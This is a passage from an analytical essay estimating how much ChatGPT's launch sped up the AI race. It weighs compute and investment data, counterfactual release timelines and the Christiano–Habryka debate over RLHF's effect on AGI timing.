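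The data are much better at ruling out a large jump than a small one. Epoch's uncertainty range for annual growth in compute after February 2022 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. If ChatGPT had permanently brought training forward by three months, each new model would have used about 50% more compute than expected, too small a difference to detect in such scattered data. Bringing it forward by a full year would have meant five times as much compute, which would probably have shown up.

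A more basic difficulty is that growth might have slowed without ChatGPT. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch now puts the increase at 3.5-fold. If a leading run had cost $80 million in 2022 (an invented figure), 3.5-fold growth would raise the cost to $280 million in 2023, $980 million in 2024, $3.4 billion in 2025 and $12 billion in 2026. The $10 billion that Microsoft was already preparing to invest in April 2022 would have paid for the runs up to 2025, but not the 2026 run. So even if the trend is unbroken, ChatGPT could have had a large effect in later years by attracting the money that sustained it.

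### Chips, funding and competitors

The supply of AI chips jumped in 2023, when new computing capacity grew about sixfold, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch says the surge followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 and that Nvidia's new H100 chip led it. All three reached the market within about six months, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

Investors also shifted toward generative AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total, although private investment in AI as a whole fell. Even if the count includes all of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, the rest was about five times the 2022 total.

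Much of this money did not pay for frontier research. Some of it bought chips for inference, and Epoch AI notes that a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. The market that ChatGPT revealed eventually paid for a great deal of research, but most of that money came years later. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, but was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's prospectus shows that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, about four times what it spent on serving customers.

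ChatGPT seems to have made the leading developers try harder more than it added to their number, which has hardly changed. OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had all trained large language models by November 2022. Epoch AI now tracks the chips of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The list changed because Google merged its two laboratories and Musk's company joined the group. More companies now build their own models just behind these leaders, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft.

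Releases became much more frequent. OpenAI took 15 months to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and almost three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only about two months to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. These steps differ in size, and a company can release models more often by putting less into each one. Counting how often the lead changes avoids some of this problem. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the record for the most capable model has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since GPT-4, or about once every four months. There is no comparable count for the years before ChatGPT.

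### How long a similar product would have taken

OpenAI already had GPT-4 and had reportedly considered launching a chat assistant alongside it in March 2023. Anthropic also had a working chatbot. Neither company needed ChatGPT's success to release a chatbot, and one based on GPT-4 would probably have been at least as popular as ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was much better than the model ChatGPT launched with.

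The likely delay depends on how much of history one changes:

| What does not happen | What probably comes next | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| The launch in November 2022 | OpenAI's assistant with GPT-4 | Three to four months |
| Any public chatbot from OpenAI | One from Microsoft, Anthropic or a start-up | Six months to a year |
| The founding of OpenAI | A large model from a company with less reason to release it | A year or more, perhaps several |

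Only the first row has a reported plan behind it. The other two are guesses, and the last is especially uncertain. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their compute and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Even so, Google already had the technology, since by the spring of 2022 it had trained PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

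The launch of ChatGPT could have sped up AI by years only if OpenAI would otherwise have kept GPT-4 from the public, and nothing suggests that it meant to. People who say that OpenAI sped up AI by years may be right, but they are usually counting GPT-3 and everything else the company did as well as ChatGPT.

### The argument over human feedback

Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT good at conversation. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a first step towards training AI to do what people want. By early 2023, some of his colleagues in AI safety thought the work had done more harm than good because it made language models easier to sell.

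Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to build this simple method before they could study how it fails. He thought other people would have developed it anyway, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. In a footnote, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

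Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that training on human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success came from this training. Apart from Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up anything similar.

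Christiano answered that GPT-3.5 was already much better than GPT-3, and that people hadn't noticed until OpenAI put it in a free chat window. He compared two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained on answers that people rated highly and the other with reinforcement learning, and thought the second was only modestly better. His critics objected that average quality is the wrong measure, because a large company cares most about how its chatbot behaves when people try to provoke it. Habryka's example was the new Bing, which he suspected Microsoft had released without full training from human feedback. This is weak evidence, because another forum user had guessed it without inside knowledge. Character.AI is some evidence for Christiano's view, because its chatbots impressed people and one commenter thought they relied mainly on examples of dialogue, though he or she allowed that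 the company might have used human feedback too.

The two men disagreed less once they used numbers. Habryka put all investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that reasonable. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's guess was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. He thought a dollar attracted by ChatGPT would speed up AGI three to five times as much as a typical dollar spent on AI, and he allowed for a small chance that the race itself would make a huge difference. Another participant thought Habryka's investment total was far too high and put the big companies' spending nearer $50 billion. In that case $10 billion would be a fifth of the total, and the effect would be larger.

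These are informed guesses from the first months of 2023, and some have held up better than others. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half as soon as he read that it had reached 100 million users, and it has since grown to more than a billion. Developers now also use large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason. Christiano's team had to build a lot of infrastructure to train language models this way, and if that experience later helped OpenAI, his estimate of a few days is probably too low.

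Both men suspected that ChatGPT's effect on timing was not its most important effect. Habryka was at least as worried that it had brought in more competitors, particularly Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the labs leading at the time.

### Scaling results, chips and China

Developers had reasons to build larger models before anyone knew how popular a chatbot could be. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei published evidence that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and compute increase. GPT-3 followed within months. By the spring of 2022 Google had built PaLM, and Microsoft and Nvidia had built a model of about the same size. Habryka himself guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done more for total investment in AI than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. The earlier work on scaling explains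 why several companies had good language models ready in November 2022, but not why Google reorganised its staff that December, since Google had known about scaling for almost three years.

Better chips made it cheaper to compete in the race. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget would take about four years to buy five times as much computing power, while developers increase their training compute fivefold every year. Most of that growth has come from buying more chips, and Epoch's *Data on AI Models* gives larger clusters as the main cause since 2018. Companies buy that many chips only if they expect a return.

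The United States and China were also already competing. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. But in its internal memo, Google attributed its change of plan to ChatGPT, not China, and Hao reports that Chinese investors began funding very large models only after ChatGPT showed that they could make money. China matters much more in explaining why American companies and officials later refused to slow down, especially after DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

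### Algorithms and what money buys

Training compute may be the wrong thing to measure. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's internal training data on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that recent gains had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) has an English summary). If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about 7 × 10^27 calculations by November 2026, some 70 times the 10^26 figure. The gap may be smaller for the largest models, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the 2026 Claude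 models, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out.

Three of Anthropic's older models illustrate what he means. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability still rose from 130 to 133 to 140, because the company had improved the reinforcement learning that followed.

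AI capability began to improve faster almost two years after ChatGPT came out. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason through a problem step by step. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If a sudden supply of money had caused the change, both companies would probably have sped up at about the same time. Each seems instead to have sped up when it got a new technique to work.

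Kaplan's statement might seem to make money unimportant, but he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Researchers need it to run experiments, produce training data and carry out reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

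progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Ten times as much research compute makes progress about 2.8 times as fast if the staff stays the same size, and ten times as fast if the staff also grows tenfold. These figures depend on exponents that one analyst assumed, but it is hard to dispute that extra compute helps less without extra staff, because someone has to test each new idea before anyone knows whether it works.

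If Kaplan is right, the hypothetical training run that would cost $12 billion in 2026 is a poor guide to how much money a developer needs. A company with much less could have stayed near the front with smaller runs and good ideas, as DeepSeek did, though it would have tested fewer ideas. Without the investment that followed ChatGPT, research would probably have continued more slowly, rather than stopping when the money for giant models ran out.

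### A judgement on each claim

The race to AGI began before ChatGPT. OpenAI and Google were already competing in 2015, and Microsoft joined in 2019 because Google was ahead. But ChatGPT started the competition for a mass market. Free chatbots existed before it, but no large company had reorganised itself because of them.

The best-supported claim is that ChatGPT brought forward a race that was already coming. It probably made Google's emergency and what followed happen three or four months sooner, and it is hard to argue for more than a year. The effect on when AGI arrives could well be smaller, because research was already advancing when the public got involved. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses together range from one to 16 weeks, and later evidence gives no strong reason to go far outside that range for the launch alone.

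ChatGPT clearly changed who joined the race and what they pursued. Meta's leaders took up a goal that one of them had called technobabble, investors moved their money from other kinds of AI to generative models, and Google put its best researchers to work on a product. ChatGPT's effect on the pace of research varied over time. Through 2023 and into 2024, no measure of training compute or capability shows a change in trend that ChatGPT would explain. By 2026, a developer like Anthropic was spending billions of dollars a quarter on research computing, which it could not have done without the customers and investors that popular chatbots had attracted. Those chatbots sped up research considerably, but without ChatGPT, most of that effect would have come a few months later from whichever other chatbot became popular first.
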